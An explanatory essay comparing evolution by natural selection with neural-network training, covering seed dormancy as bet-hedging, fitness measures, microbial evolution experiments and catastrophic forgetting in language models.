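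Bad luck that affects seeds independently averages out within a year, but a drought affects every carrier at once. If the wind scattered the seeds each year over many valleys, half of them wet and half dry, a type that always germinated would grow fivefold every year and outcompete the others. The score therefore adds copies across carriers living at the same time and multiplies growth factors across years.

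### Seeds in the Sonoran Desert

Clauss and Venable tested the model on *Plantago insularis*, a common winter annual of the south-western United States. They used rainfall records to estimate what proportion of winters with enough rain for germination also had enough rain afterwards for the plants to set seed. If Y is large, the best f is close to this proportion. They then counted seedlings and ungerminated seeds at four sites over four winters.

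| Site | Mean winter rain | Best fraction according to the model | Average fraction observed | Range over four winters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 69 mm | 10% | 29% | 0–97% |
| Gila Bend | 99 mm | 56% | 48% | 6–89% |
| Organ Pipe | 142 mm | 63% | 68% | 53–81% |
| Florence | 171 mm | 78% | 68% | 54–84% |

Fewer seeds germinated at the drier sites, as the model predicts, but the match is loose. At Sentinel, two of the winters had less than 10 mm of rain, which is too little for germination by Clauss and Venable's threshold. In the other two, 18 and 97 per cent of the seeds germinated. Drought explains much of the low average there, whereas the model's 10 per cent applies only to winters with enough rain. In experiments, however, seeds from drier sites germinated under less restrictive conditions. Clauss and Venable concluded that the seeds' responses and the weather together produced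 the pattern in the field.

Venable (2007), in *Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals*, had better data on risk, with 22 years of survival and seed production records for 10 species. Species whose reproductive success varied more from year to year had lower average germination fractions, and their success also tended to depend more on rain in the growing season. Venable calls this a definitive test. It confirms the direction of the effect with measured risks instead of risks inferred from the climate, but data from ten species can't show that each one has the exact germination fraction that maximises growth.

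Seeds may also respond to cues. If seeds could detect a good year with certainty, they could all germinate in good years and stay dormant in bad ones, and growth in the example would rise from 1.67 to √10, or about 3.16. To separate risk-spreading from this kind of prediction, Gremer, Kimball and Venable modelled germination timing within and between years for 12 species in *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*.

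### Adding losses and multiplying probabilities

Training on shuffled data tends to lower the arithmetic average of the losses. If an engineer scored plants by yearly growth and averaged the scores over shuffled years, the average would be 1 + 4f. This is highest at f = 1, so training would produce the plant that dies out. If the loss were instead the negative logarithm of growth, the same procedure would produce f = 0.44.

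Many networks use a logarithmic loss. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If it gave two successive words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, its two losses add up to the negative logarithm of their product, 0.05. A model that gave a probability of zero to a word that did occur would have an infinite loss, however well it predicted everything else. Similarly, a single year in which every seedling dies ends the line of a plant without dormant seeds, no matter how well it did in other years.

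When Y is large, the resemblance is almost exact. Growth is then close to f × Y in a good year and equal to (1 − f) × s in a bad one. Y and s are the same for every type, so the types differ only in f and 1 − f. A forecaster who gives a good year probability f every year assigns these same probabilities to good and bad years. The forecaster's average logarithmic loss is lowest when f equals p, the frequency of good years, so the best germination fraction approaches p.

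### Selection as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule revises the probabilities of rival hypotheses in light of evidence. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, which is how probable the hypothesis made the evidence, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The replicator equation for separate generations does the same calculation, with each type's share of the population as the prior and its fitness as the likelihood. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, found this match independently.

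Suppose that half of a plant population has f = 0.8 and half has f = 0.4, with Y = 10. To make the match exact, let a fungus kill all dormant seeds in wet years. After one good year:

| Selection | Values | Bayes' rule | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each type | 0.5, 0.5 | Prior probability | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Fitness | 8, 4 | Likelihood | 0.8, 0.4 |
| Average fitness | 6 | Probability of the evidence | 0.6 |
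| New share | 0.67, 0.33 | Revised probability | 0.67, 0.33 |

Each fitness is ten times the corresponding likelihood. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) includes a factor like this for each environment and notes that it cancels when types compete. If the next year is bad, the share of the first type and the probability of the hypothesis that 80 per cent of years are good both fall from 0.67 to 0.40.

Shalizi uses the match to ask what happens in the long run when every hypothesis is somewhat wrong. Under certain conditions, probability concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the process producing the data. In biological terms, selection drives the population to the peaks of long-run fitness, even though the environment keeps fluctuating. The main condition is that each type's average log fitness converges to a fixed value. Shalizi adds that nearly all the results would hold for other loss functions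 with the same multiplicative updating, provided the average loss also converges.

The match with Bayesian updating fails when a type's fitness depends on how common other types are. An orange lizard's fitness depends on how many blue ones there are, but a hypothesis's likelihood does not depend on how probable its rivals are. Harper therefore treats Bayesian updating as a special case of the replicator equation. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) notes that the match holds only for selection without mutation in an infinite population, and that many other processes of proportional growth have the same form without being inference. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) calls the analogy "little more than a match of labels". That may be true of it as an explanation of how plants adapt, but the algebra shows that a product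 of yearly fitnesses and a sum of logarithmic losses rank the types in the same order.

### Small populations and short periods

The type with the highest geometric mean growth can still be less likely to survive than another type. Smith and colleagues simulated a plant with a seed bank in which 95 per cent of years were good and 95 per cent of dormant seeds survived each year. In an empty habitat, a type's average log growth was highest when about 80 per cent of its seeds germinated. But its chance of lasting at least 20 generations was highest at a much lower fraction, because a high fraction makes the population fluctuate more and a small lineage can easily die out.

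Smith and colleagues then introduced pairs of new types, one with a germination fraction slightly above that of the residents and one slightly below, to see whether either would take over. When chance affected which newcomer succeeded, the population evolved a lower germination fraction than the geometric mean predicted. They kept the populations very small, averaging roughly 25 to 80 adults, to exaggerate the effect of luck. Both calculations used the same rules for births and deaths and differed only in how they measured long-term success.

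*On geometric mean fitness* describes a similar result for animals such as coral reef fish that compete for a limited number of sites. When sites are few, a rare allele's chance of taking over is a better measure than the geometric mean, but the geometric mean becomes correct as the population grows. Under weak selection, the type that will eventually win may stay close to extinction for a long time.

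The reply concludes that no measure of fitness is correct for every model and every question. It recommends a measure under which no rival can invade the highest-scoring type once that type is established. The geometric mean meets this condition in the standard models of fluctuating environments. Smith and colleagues, for their part, do not claim that selection maximises any version of fitness.

"Leave more copies" could mean maximising the average count, the average log growth or the chance of lasting, and the three can favour different plants. This is a difficulty for anyone who calls evolution's objective exact and simple. A defender can reply that nobody chooses between them in nature. Seeds germinate, set seed or die, and the copies left each year determine what the next year starts with. The three measures are biologists' summaries of where this process leads, and they differ because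 biologists use them to answer different questions.

For large populations over long periods, the defender can also name a single objective, the average log fitness that lineages climb in Grimmer's derivation. For genome g, it is

p₁ × log W₁(g) + p₂ × log W₂(g) + …,

where W₁, W₂ and so on are its expected copies per carrier in each kind of year, and p₁, p₂ and so on are how often those years occur. This is an arithmetic average, as in training, but the logarithm comes in only after averaging over all the carriers in a year. It can't apply to each seed separately, because most seeds leave no copies and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

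### When good years become rarer

The frequencies of good and bad years in that formula depend on the climate, so the long-run objective changes if the climate does. If good years fall from 50 to 30 per cent in the example, the best germination fraction drops from 0.44 to 0.22. Plants that keep the old fraction then multiply by 1.07 a year, down from 1.67, while plants that germinate at 0.22 multiply by 1.17.

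William Cuello and colleagues also found that adjusting brings only a small gain, in a more realistic setting. *Weather the storm by spreading your investments* (Ortiz-Ross, 2025) describes their models of ten Sonoran annuals, based on 30 years of data. In the models, all ten species became less abundant under predicted rainfall, and letting each one switch immediately to its new best germination strategy reduced the decline only slightly. Lower average rainfall did more damage than less reliable rainfall, and the species that coped best were often those whose dormant seeds survived well.

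## Yeast, bacteria and evolved circuits under constant and alternating conditions

Researchers can control whether and when the environment changes for microbes in a laboratory, which they can't do with the weather over a desert. They can keep a population in the same medium (the liquid the microbes grow in) for decades or move it to a new one at set times, which is as close as biology comes to choosing the training data.

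### Twelve populations on glucose

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain and grew them all on glucose. Every day, 1 per cent of each population goes into fresh medium, according to *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*. The bacteria then multiply about a hundredfold before the next transfer, which takes 6.6 doublings, or roughly 2,400 generations a year. By 2021 the experiment had passed 75,000 generations, according to *Bacterial evolution during human infection*.

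Researchers store samples of each population every 500 generations so that they can compare the bacteria with their ancestors. They mix the two in equal proportions, let them grow for one cycle and count colonies before and after. If the ancestral cells double five times while the evolved cells double seven times, the evolved bacteria have a relative fitness of 7/5, or 1.4. Small differences in this ratio mean large differences in the number of descendants. In this example, each evolved cell leaves 128 descendants, compared with 32 for each ancestral cell.

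In *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, Lenski reports that the populations' fitness rose in steps for roughly the first 2,000 generations, as one highly beneficial mutation after another took over. Later gains came much more slowly. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues tested whether fitness was approaching an upper limit by fitting two curves to 50,000 generations of measurements: a hyperbola, which levels off, and a power law, which rises ever more slowly but has no limit.

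The hyperbola and the power law are hard to tell apart for a long time. The curves below use round numbers of about the right size, not the fitted values. With t as the number of generations, the hyperbola is 1 + 0.8t/(t + 5,000) and the power law is (1 + t/200)^0.1.

| Generations | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| 10,000 | 1.53 | 1.48 |
| 50,000 | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.80 | 2.34 |

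Both kinds of curve fitted the data well, but the power law fitted much better. It also accurately forecast later fitness when the researchers used only the early part of the data, such as the first 20,000 generations. Lenski notes that a simple model produces a power-law curve by assuming that lineages with different useful mutations compete, so some of those mutations are lost, and that a useful mutation helps less in a cell that is already very fit.

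These bacteria were still improving after 50,000 generations in a constant environment, although *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* points out that people had often presumed organisms stop improving unless their environment changes. A lineage's continued evolution therefore doesn't show that its objective is changing, since the lineage may just be far from a fixed fitness peak.

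New raw material for evolution also keeps appearing. Proto-genes are stretches of DNA that were not genes but have begun to be read like genes. A study listed on the experiment's website, The LTEE, found that they arise frequently in the 12 populations and can persist. Most of the mutations that produced them occurred early, often in the first 20,000 generations.

### Abilities that go unused

Under constant conditions, selection also no longer preserves abilities that are useful only when conditions change. *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing* examined yeast from a chemostat, a vessel that supplies nutrients at a steady rate. Mutations that disabled the signalling pathways cells use to sense and respond to outside changes were an advantage there. The researchers then starved 18 clones carrying such mutations, and all of them died off faster than ordinary yeast.

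To find the cause, they tested nine strains with one mutation each. Four of these also survived starvation poorly. Earlier work had shown that mutations in three of the four affected genes were each beneficial on their own in a glucose-limited chemostat. So at least some of the damage came directly from changes that selection had favoured, rather than from harmful mutations that happened to be in the same cells.

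These side effects are partly predictable. *Dynamics and variability in the pleiotropic effects of adaptation* followed hundreds of yeast populations in three environments for 1,000 generations and regularly tested them in other environments. Populations that had evolved in the same environment showed similar strengths and weaknesses in the others, and these patterns emerged within the first several hundred generations. Differences among these populations tended to grow with time.

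### When the bacteria change the flask

Lenski's researchers keep the glucose and the routine the same, but they don't control how the bacteria affect one another. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017) sequenced DNA from all 12 populations every 500 generations in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*. In some populations, two lineages coexisted for more than 10,000 generations while new mutations kept taking over within each.

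If the lineages had competed only on how well they consumed glucose, one should have replaced the other much sooner. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* gives ecological interactions as the likely explanation. In one population, experiments have shown that each lineage has an advantage when rare. This could happen if, for example, one lineage feeds on waste the other releases.

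*Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* reports that such partnerships took about 16,000 generations on average to appear in Lenski's experiment. It found none in its own cultures, which ran for up to about 3,000 generations. Once they appear, even an environment kept as constant as Lenski's has something like the lizards' problem. In the notation W_e(g), the experimenters fix only the part of e that they supply, such as the growth medium.

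### Yeast in ten media

Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*, deliberately changed the conditions to explain a contradiction between laboratory tests and comparisons between species. In laboratory tests of thousands of mutations in microbes, about 1 per cent of the mutations that alter a protein are beneficial. By the formula given earlier, a new mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has about a 2 per cent chance of escaping early extinction. A neutral mutation's chance of taking over is one divided by the population size, or one in ten million for the population size they use for yeast. They calculate that about 99 per cent of the protein changes that take over should be beneficial. In comparisons between species, however, most such changes appear to have made little difference to fitness.

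They attribute this to antagonistic pleiotropy, meaning that a mutation useful in one environment is often harmful in the next. The environment changes before the mutation can take over the population, and selection then removes it. Selection doesn't remove neutral mutations in this way, so they make up most of the changes that last.

To test this, Song and colleagues set up ten changing environments, each made up of ten media, with 12 yeast populations per environment. The populations evolved for 800 generations, 80 in each medium, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Researchers reveal a groundbreaking new theory of evolution*. The researchers compared these with populations that had stayed in a single medium. They sequenced one clone from each population and counted a mutation as beneficial if the same gene had mutated in at least two of the 12 replicates.

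A reviewer said that a threshold of two seemed low, but each population had only about ten mutations. If 120 mutations fell at random on yeast's roughly 6,000 genes, we would expect only about one pair to hit the same gene. Song and colleagues estimated from a simulation that about 10 per cent of the mutations they called beneficial were false positives.

Overall, beneficial mutations made up a smaller share of the total in changing environments than in constant ones. The difference was statistically significant in five of the ten individual comparisons and clearer with all ten combined. The rate of protein-altering changes relative to silent ones was also lower in changing environments, at roughly 0.8 to 1.8, compared with roughly 1.5 to 2 in constant ones. A higher ratio suggests that selection has favoured more changes to proteins.

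The reviewers raised some fair doubts in their published reviews. One was that a mutation found in one clone may not have spread to the whole population. Song and colleagues replied that this would inflate the count of beneficial mutations more in changing environments, so the true difference is probably larger. A reviewer also objected that the results did not show whether beneficial mutations had become neutral or harmful after a change. Song and colleagues agreed and rewrote the sentence to say that frequent changes prevent beneficial mutations from taking over.

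The University of Michigan, where senior author Jianzhi Zhang has his laboratory, describes populations as in a "perpetual chase" of a changing environment. The fittest genotype, which they are evolving toward, changes with the growth medium. SciTechDaily reports Zhang's caveat that the mutation data come from single-celled organisms and may not apply to humans. Olivier Tenaillon, one of the reviewers, thought such tracking might be less likely in animals and plants because they live longer, so their fitness already averages over many conditions.

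### How fast the conditions change

Eighty generations in one medium can be too few for a useful mutation to spread. A mutation with a 5 per cent advantage multiplies about 50-fold relative to its rivals in that time. If it starts as one cell in ten million, it is still only about one in 200,000 when the medium changes. It would need about 330 generations in the same medium to reach half of the population.

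*Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* explains that when the environment changes quickly enough, a mutation's fate depends on its average effect on log fitness, weighted by the time spent in each environment. The desert seed comparison used the same kind of average. A mutation with effects of +0.05 in one environment and −0.03 in the other, with equal time in each, has an average effect of +0.01. If the environment switches every five generations, the mutation's numbers relative to its rivals grow by 28 per cent and then shrink by 14 per cent. The net gain is about 10 per cent every ten generations, so the mutation spreads much as it would with a steady 1 per cent advantage.

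If the environment switches every 1,000 generations instead, a mutation that arises early in a favourable spell and survives its first few generations takes over the population long before the spell ends. It would do so even if its effects were +0.05 in that environment and −0.07 in the other, which would make it harmful on average. When the environment changes, selection favours whatever reverses or compensates for the mutation. The population adapts to each environment in turn, and the average over both has little influence on the result.

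Cvijovic, Good and colleagues (2015), in *Fate of a mutation in a fluctuating environment*, used mathematical analysis to study cases between these extremes. They found that a mutation's average effect may not determine its fate, even if the mutation lives through many changes of environment before it takes over or dies out. Fluctuations make selection less efficient across a wide range of conditions, partly because of luck. A new mutation begins in one individual, and it is much more likely to survive if it arises at the start of a good spell, when it has time to multiply, than if it arises just before a bad one.

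McEnany and Good report in *Rapid Evolution in a Fluctuating Environment* that a mutation that is sensitive to the environment can be exponentially more likely to take over than one that has the same average effect but isn't sensitive. Where sensitive mutations are common, the most successful lineages collect them in step with the environmental changes, so that their trade-offs cancel. For example, if one mutation has effects of +0.05 and −0.03 in two environments and another has −0.03 and +0.05, together they give a gain of 0.02 in both, even though each is harmful in one.

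The one-parameter model from the beginning behaves similarly at the extremes. If gradient descent alternates between datasets A and B at every step, with each step a tenth of the slope, θ settles into moving between 4.4 and 5.6, close to the best value for the mixture. With long runs on each dataset, θ moves between about 0 and 10, as before. In large networks, such long runs also lead to forgetting. Both schedules use the same scoring rule and proportions of data, so we cannot predict where a learner will end up from these alone.

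Tenaillon noted in the review that yeast could fall at either end of this range, depending on how often the environment changes. With slower changes, ordinary adaptation would predominate, and with faster ones, beneficial alleles would barely increase. In Song and colleagues' simulations, which switched environments every 2 to 200 generations, allele frequencies fluctuated more widely when each environment lasted longer. Most of the temporarily beneficial mutations in these simulations fail to take over because their average effect is negative. In older models the average is about zero or positive, but Song and colleagues find that only a negative average matches both lines of evidence from real genomes.

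### Logic circuits with a switching target

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved electronic circuits in a computer, changing the target on a schedule. *Facilitated Variation*, a later study of the same kind of circuit, explains the method. Each genome is a string of bits that describes how to wire simple logic gates together. A circuit's fitness is the fraction of all possible inputs for which it gives the right output. The program copies the circuits with high fitness, adds mutations and repeats.

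Kashtan and Alon's circuits had four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, each either true or false. The two targets were

G1 = (X differs from Y) and (Z differs from W),
G2 = (X differs from Y) or (Z differs from W).

Both targets use the same two comparisons and differ only in how they combine them. G1 and G2 require different outputs for eight of the 16 possible inputs, those in which the two values differ in exactly one pair. A circuit that is perfect for G1 therefore drops from a fitness of 1 to 0.5 when the target changes to G2.

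With G1 alone as the target, the circuits evolved tangled wiring that worked but had no separate parts. When the target switched between G1 and G2 every 20 generations, they evolved one module for each comparison and another to combine the results. These modular circuits could adapt to each switch within a few generations because only the combining module needed rewiring, while a tangled circuit might have needed changes throughout.

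Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, note that switching targets in this way can also help evolution find solutions dramatically faster than a constant target does, and give a model simple enough to solve by algebra. The speedup depends on successive targets sharing the same sub-problems, because evolution would have nothing useful to carry over if each new target were a random function.

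The rate of environmental change also affects how well populations adapt. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* used Avida, a program in which small pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete. Populations that had evolved under an intermediate rate of change adapted faster to new switches, whether these came quickly or slowly, than populations that had evolved under slower or faster change. Evidence from nature is weaker. One comparison found more modular metabolic networks in bacteria from variable habitats, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* questions this finding.

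### Is a new target a new environment?

Kashtan and Alon changed the target itself. Their experiment may therefore be a better example than any moth for critics who deny that the objective is fixed, but that depends on which outcome we think the program scores.

If the outcome is a circuit's answer to one input, then the rule for rewarding outcomes changed when the goal switched between G1 and G2. The answer "true" is right under G2 and wrong under G1 when X differs from Y or Z differs from W, but not both. For those eight inputs, the switch resembles Sotala's example of rewarding AlphaGo for winning and then for losing.

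If the outcome is instead the number of copies a circuit leaves, the rule stayed the same, because the target is part of the circuit's environment, just as birds and bark are part of a moth's. Researchers in this field often describe changing targets this way. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* interprets a change of goal as a change in a species' habitat. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, another study of digital organisms, "environmental fluctuations" are changes to the set of functions that earn a reward.

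Counting copies describes nature better, because nobody specifies the right answers there, but it complicates the comparison with machine learning. By the same reasoning, an engineer who replaces a neural network's loss function has only changed the environment in which possible parameter settings compete. The claim that "Changing environments are like changing the training set" is therefore one of two ways to draw the analogy. A new environment may correspond to new data, if we match the network's loss with the count of copies, or to a new loss function, if we match it with the conditions that decide the count.

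In the circuits, a small change to the set-up turns one translation into the other. If each circuit is given a fifth input that is true whenever G2 applies, both targets fit into one unchanging function of five inputs, which equals G1 when the fifth input is false and G2 when it is true. The timetable then determines only which inputs come up. This works because the designer can put everything that matters about the target into the input. The circuits can now also respond to the fifth input instead of evolving again after each switch.

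### How a response to conditions can evolve

Biologists call such a response plasticity, meaning that one genome produces different traits in different conditions. The need for plasticity can produce modules. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modules evolve when a genotype has to acquire new patterns of gene activity while keeping its old ones, for example in different parts of a body, and that this doesn't require a target that fluctuates over time.

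Plasticity is harder to explain when conditions change more slowly than generations pass. Each generation then meets only one environment. Selection within that generation depends on how individuals do in that environment, so it can't favour an animal for what it would have done in another environment. In the earlier example, plain dark moths outcompeted colour-changing moths, which had a small fitness penalty, for as long as the soot lasted. One possible explanation for plasticity is that lineages without it decline or die out over many changes of environment.

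Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) show in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* that plasticity can evolve without this competition between lineages. They propose that it is a by-product of inefficient short-term selection, which they explain using the idea of a learning rate, the size of the steps in training.

A simple model shows how this can work. An animal's coat is a + b × cue, where a is the coat it grows regardless of weather, b is its plasticity, and the cue is +1 in warm weather and −1 in cold. The best coat is +1 (thin) in warm weather and −1 (thick) in cold. Both a and b start at 0, and in each generation selection changes each of them by a tenth of the gap between the actual coat and the best one.

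In a warm generation, raising *a* or *b* thins the coat equally well, so both rise to 0.1. In a cold generation, a thicker coat requires a lower *a* or a higher *b*, so *a* falls back to 0 and *b* rises to 0.2. As warm and cold generations alternate, the changes in *a* cancel out while *b* keeps rising. After ten of each, *b* is about 0.89 and the animals are close to the best coat in both kinds of weather, even though selection didn't favour plasticity over a fixed coat in any generation.

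Now suppose that each spell lasts for thousands of generations and that plasticity carries a small penalty. In a warm spell, the population soon has the right coat, and selection then favours animals that grow it with less plasticity. Eventually a is 1 and b is 0. These values suit the warm spell, but by adapting to it so quickly the population has lost the plasticity that would have helped when the cold returned. Rago and colleagues likewise find that populations that adapt quickly follow short-term optima, whereas those that change less in each environment can evolve plasticity.

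This model depends on a reliable cue and on one response that suits both kinds of weather. Song and colleagues note that real plasticity often does not meet these conditions. Recent studies of gene activity found that most plastic responses to new environments were harmful, and they suggest that a plastic response that helps across many environments may be as hard to evolve as a mutation that does. They leave open whether plasticity and genetic tracking deal with changes on different timescales.

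## A neural network trained on one dataset after another

Kashtan and Alon changed their circuits' target every 20 generations. Developers of language models also train in stages, first on a broad range of text and then on narrower material. Some stages change only the data, while others also change the loss function. People disagree about whether a new environment changes evolution's objective, but in machine learning the training code shows whether the loss function has changed.

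### What a step on new data does to old skills

When a network trains on dataset D, each step of gradient descent is

new θ = θ − η × ∇L_D(θ).

Here η is the learning rate, or step size, and ∇L_D(θ) is the list of slopes of the landscape L_D, one for each parameter. A new dataset changes the slopes, and so the direction of the step, but not the scoring rule.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out this step for a dataset B and points out that it can greatly increase the loss on an earlier dataset A. For a small step, the change in A's loss is approximately

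−η × (∇L_A · ∇L_B),

where the dot means multiplying the two slopes for each parameter and adding up the results. If the slopes mostly agree, training on B also helps with A. If they mostly disagree, it does harm.

In the one-parameter model, no value of θ suited both datasets. But a network can lose an old skill even when some setting of its parameters would suit both tasks. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and predicts u × x₁ + v × x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). Task A has one input, (1, 1), and the right answer is 1. Task B has one input, (0, 1), and the right answer is 2. The scoring rule for both tasks is squared error.

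| Training | u | v | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| A, then B | 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 0 |
| A and B mixed | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In task B, x₁ is 0, so training changes only v. This ruins the network's answer to A, because B's loss doesn't depend on A. Training on a mixture of A and B finds the one setting that fits both.

Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 as "catastrophic interference". In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks.

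### How much language models forget

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching a language model something new. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained dozens of copies of a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks of abilities such as common sense and programming.

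Scores on the old benchmarks barely changed as the model improved at the new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern when the researchers tested it on opening and closing drawers.

The best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model and the retrained one, averaged over questions from the new task. For one question it is

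KL = the sum over all answers y of π₀(y) × log(π₀(y)/π(y)),

where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y and π(y) is the retrained model's probability. Suppose the original model chooses evenly between two answers. If training shifts the odds to 60:40, the divergence is 0.02. If it shifts them to 90:10, the divergence is 0.51.

Shenfeld and colleagues also built a toy version that they could train to completion many times. A small network learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many ways of answering were equally good. The KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the size of the changes to its weights explained only 34 to 58 per cent, depending on the measure. For the language models,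 the KL divergence explained 71 per cent.

They attribute this to reinforcement learning starting from answers the model already gives. Discarding a model's wrong answers and keeping the right ones in their existing proportions produces the always-correct model closest to the original in KL divergence. Training on answers from elsewhere can move the model much further from the original. Two further tests support this explanation. Supervised training on answers from a model that had been through reinforcement learning caused as little forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. In the toy version, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less. Forgetting therefore depended more on what the network learned to output than on which of the two loss functions it trained on.

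This evidence comes from small and medium-sized models, and other researchers found a weaker relationship. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27 per cent of the variation. A theorem in *TMS* (2026) limits the change in a model's average score to the average of √(2 × KL), provided the divergence is measured on the old tasks. A divergence of 0.02 on every question would then allow a change of at most 20 percentage points. Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task, so the theorem doesn't apply to their predictor. Their support for it is empirical, and they say they don't know the mechanism behind it.

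### Suppressed or erased

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that forgotten knowledge can survive for a long time, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it as "destroyed". They trained small language models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then on sequences that used only some of its rules. In one experiment they removed half the rules at every level. The loss function was next-word prediction in both stages.

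The models soon stopped producing sequences with the removed rules. But they could still interpret such a sequence in their input and predict what came next, and they lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap between the two kinds of forgetting in a model trained on text in two languages and then on only one.

Halving the learning rate doubles the time before the model stops using the removed rules, but quadruples the time before it can no longer interpret them. We would expect this if the new data push the behaviour in a definite direction while random noise in the training steps slowly wears away the underlying knowledge. Unused genes decay in a similar way, through mutations that selection no longer removes, so in both cases an ability can disappear without ever being penalised.

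### Sourbut's proof

A gradient step depends on the current data. To compare training with evolution, we also need to know whether mutation and selection produce steps of the same kind. Oly Sourbut proves in a LessWrong post that a very simple version of mutation and selection does so on average.

One parent has two offspring, an exact copy and a mutant. One of them becomes the next parent, and the fitter one has the better chance. Suppose fitness rises by 1 for every unit the genome moves north and doesn't change from east to west. A mutation moves the genome 0.1 units north, south, east or west, with equal probability. If the mutant's chance of becoming the next parent is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is its fitness minus the copy's, a northern mutant has a 52.5 per cent chance, a southern one 47.5 per cent, and an eastern or western one 50 per cent. The eastern and western moves cancel out,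 so the average step is 0.00125 units north, the direction in which fitness rises fastest.

The general proof replaces the four directions with all possible ones. It relies on six assumptions, and Sourbut discusses what happens without each.

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| The fitness function is fixed | Each step still climbs the current slope, but the whole process is more like self-play in a population |
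| The genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers | DNA has no exact slope, only differences between nearby genomes |
| Mutations are equally likely in all directions | The average step leans towards the more common mutations |
| Mutations are extremely small | Selection follows a rough estimate of the slope |
| The population has only one or two members | The proof still works if each mutation takes over or dies out before the next appears |
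| Organisms do not exchange genes | With thorough mixing of genes, many tiny mutations can spread at once and the result returns |

The last case requires a population that never splits into separate species. Sourbut also notes that the models leave out, among other things, learning during life and genes that bias inheritance toward themselves, such as *t* in mice.

Sourbut's proof assumes a fixed fitness function, so it can't be evidence that evolution has one. It shows that if a fitness landscape stays fixed long enough to have a slope, selection follows that slope.

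### The argument in the comments

A commenter objected that Sourbut's model of natural selection is not equivalent to stochastic gradient descent, where the randomness comes from the examples in each batch. Suppose two weights have slopes that average zero over the whole dataset but always rise and fall together from batch to batch. Training would move those weights together, while Sourbut's mutations would move them independently. The commenter also pointed out that the step size in Sourbut's model can depend on the steepness of the slope in ways that a constant learning rate wouldn't allow. Also, real selection means having more or fewer descendants than the population average, whereas each generation in the model has exactly one survivor.

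The commenter was not impressed that a gradient appeared in the algebra. If tiny mutations are equally likely in every direction, only the slope of the fitness function can favour one direction over another. A gradient would also appear for nearly any other method that relies on small local trials.

Sourbut replied that a range of environments could supply the missing correlations, and that one version of the proof covers larger populations. Many of the methods engineers use also rescale their steps, so Sourbut thought it fair to place selection in the same broad family. The commenter answered that engineers keep inventing new methods in that family because the differences matter. For example, the popular method Adam is much faster than plain stochastic gradient descent and finds solutions with different characteristics.

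An earlier paper answers the question about step size. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, add a random number with variance σ² to every weight of a network. If the loss doesn't rise, they keep the mutation. If it rises by ΔU, they keep it with probability exp(−β × ΔU), where β measures the strictness of selection. For very small mutations, the average change per step is

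−(βσ²/2) × ∇U,

which is gradient descent with a constant learning rate of βσ²/2. If selection is so strict that no harmful mutation survives, the average step instead has a length of σ/√(2π), however steep the slope.

The commenter's objection about step size therefore applies to very strict selection but not milder selection. The objection about noise still holds, since the noise in this result is equally strong in all directions. Whitelam and colleagues also say that more complicated schemes, such as those with interacting populations, don't reduce to simple gradient descent.

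### Links that allow for whole populations

Frank's four-part equation covers populations of any size. We calculate its push towards better performance by fitting a straight line to fitness against a trait. The change due to selection is the slope of that line multiplied by the trait's variance, divided by average fitness. In the earlier moth example, fitness rises by 0.2 from pale to dark and the variance in colour is 0.25. Multiplying them gives the covariance of 0.05 in the Price equation. As with the regression version of Hamilton's rule, we can fit such a line to any population after the fact.

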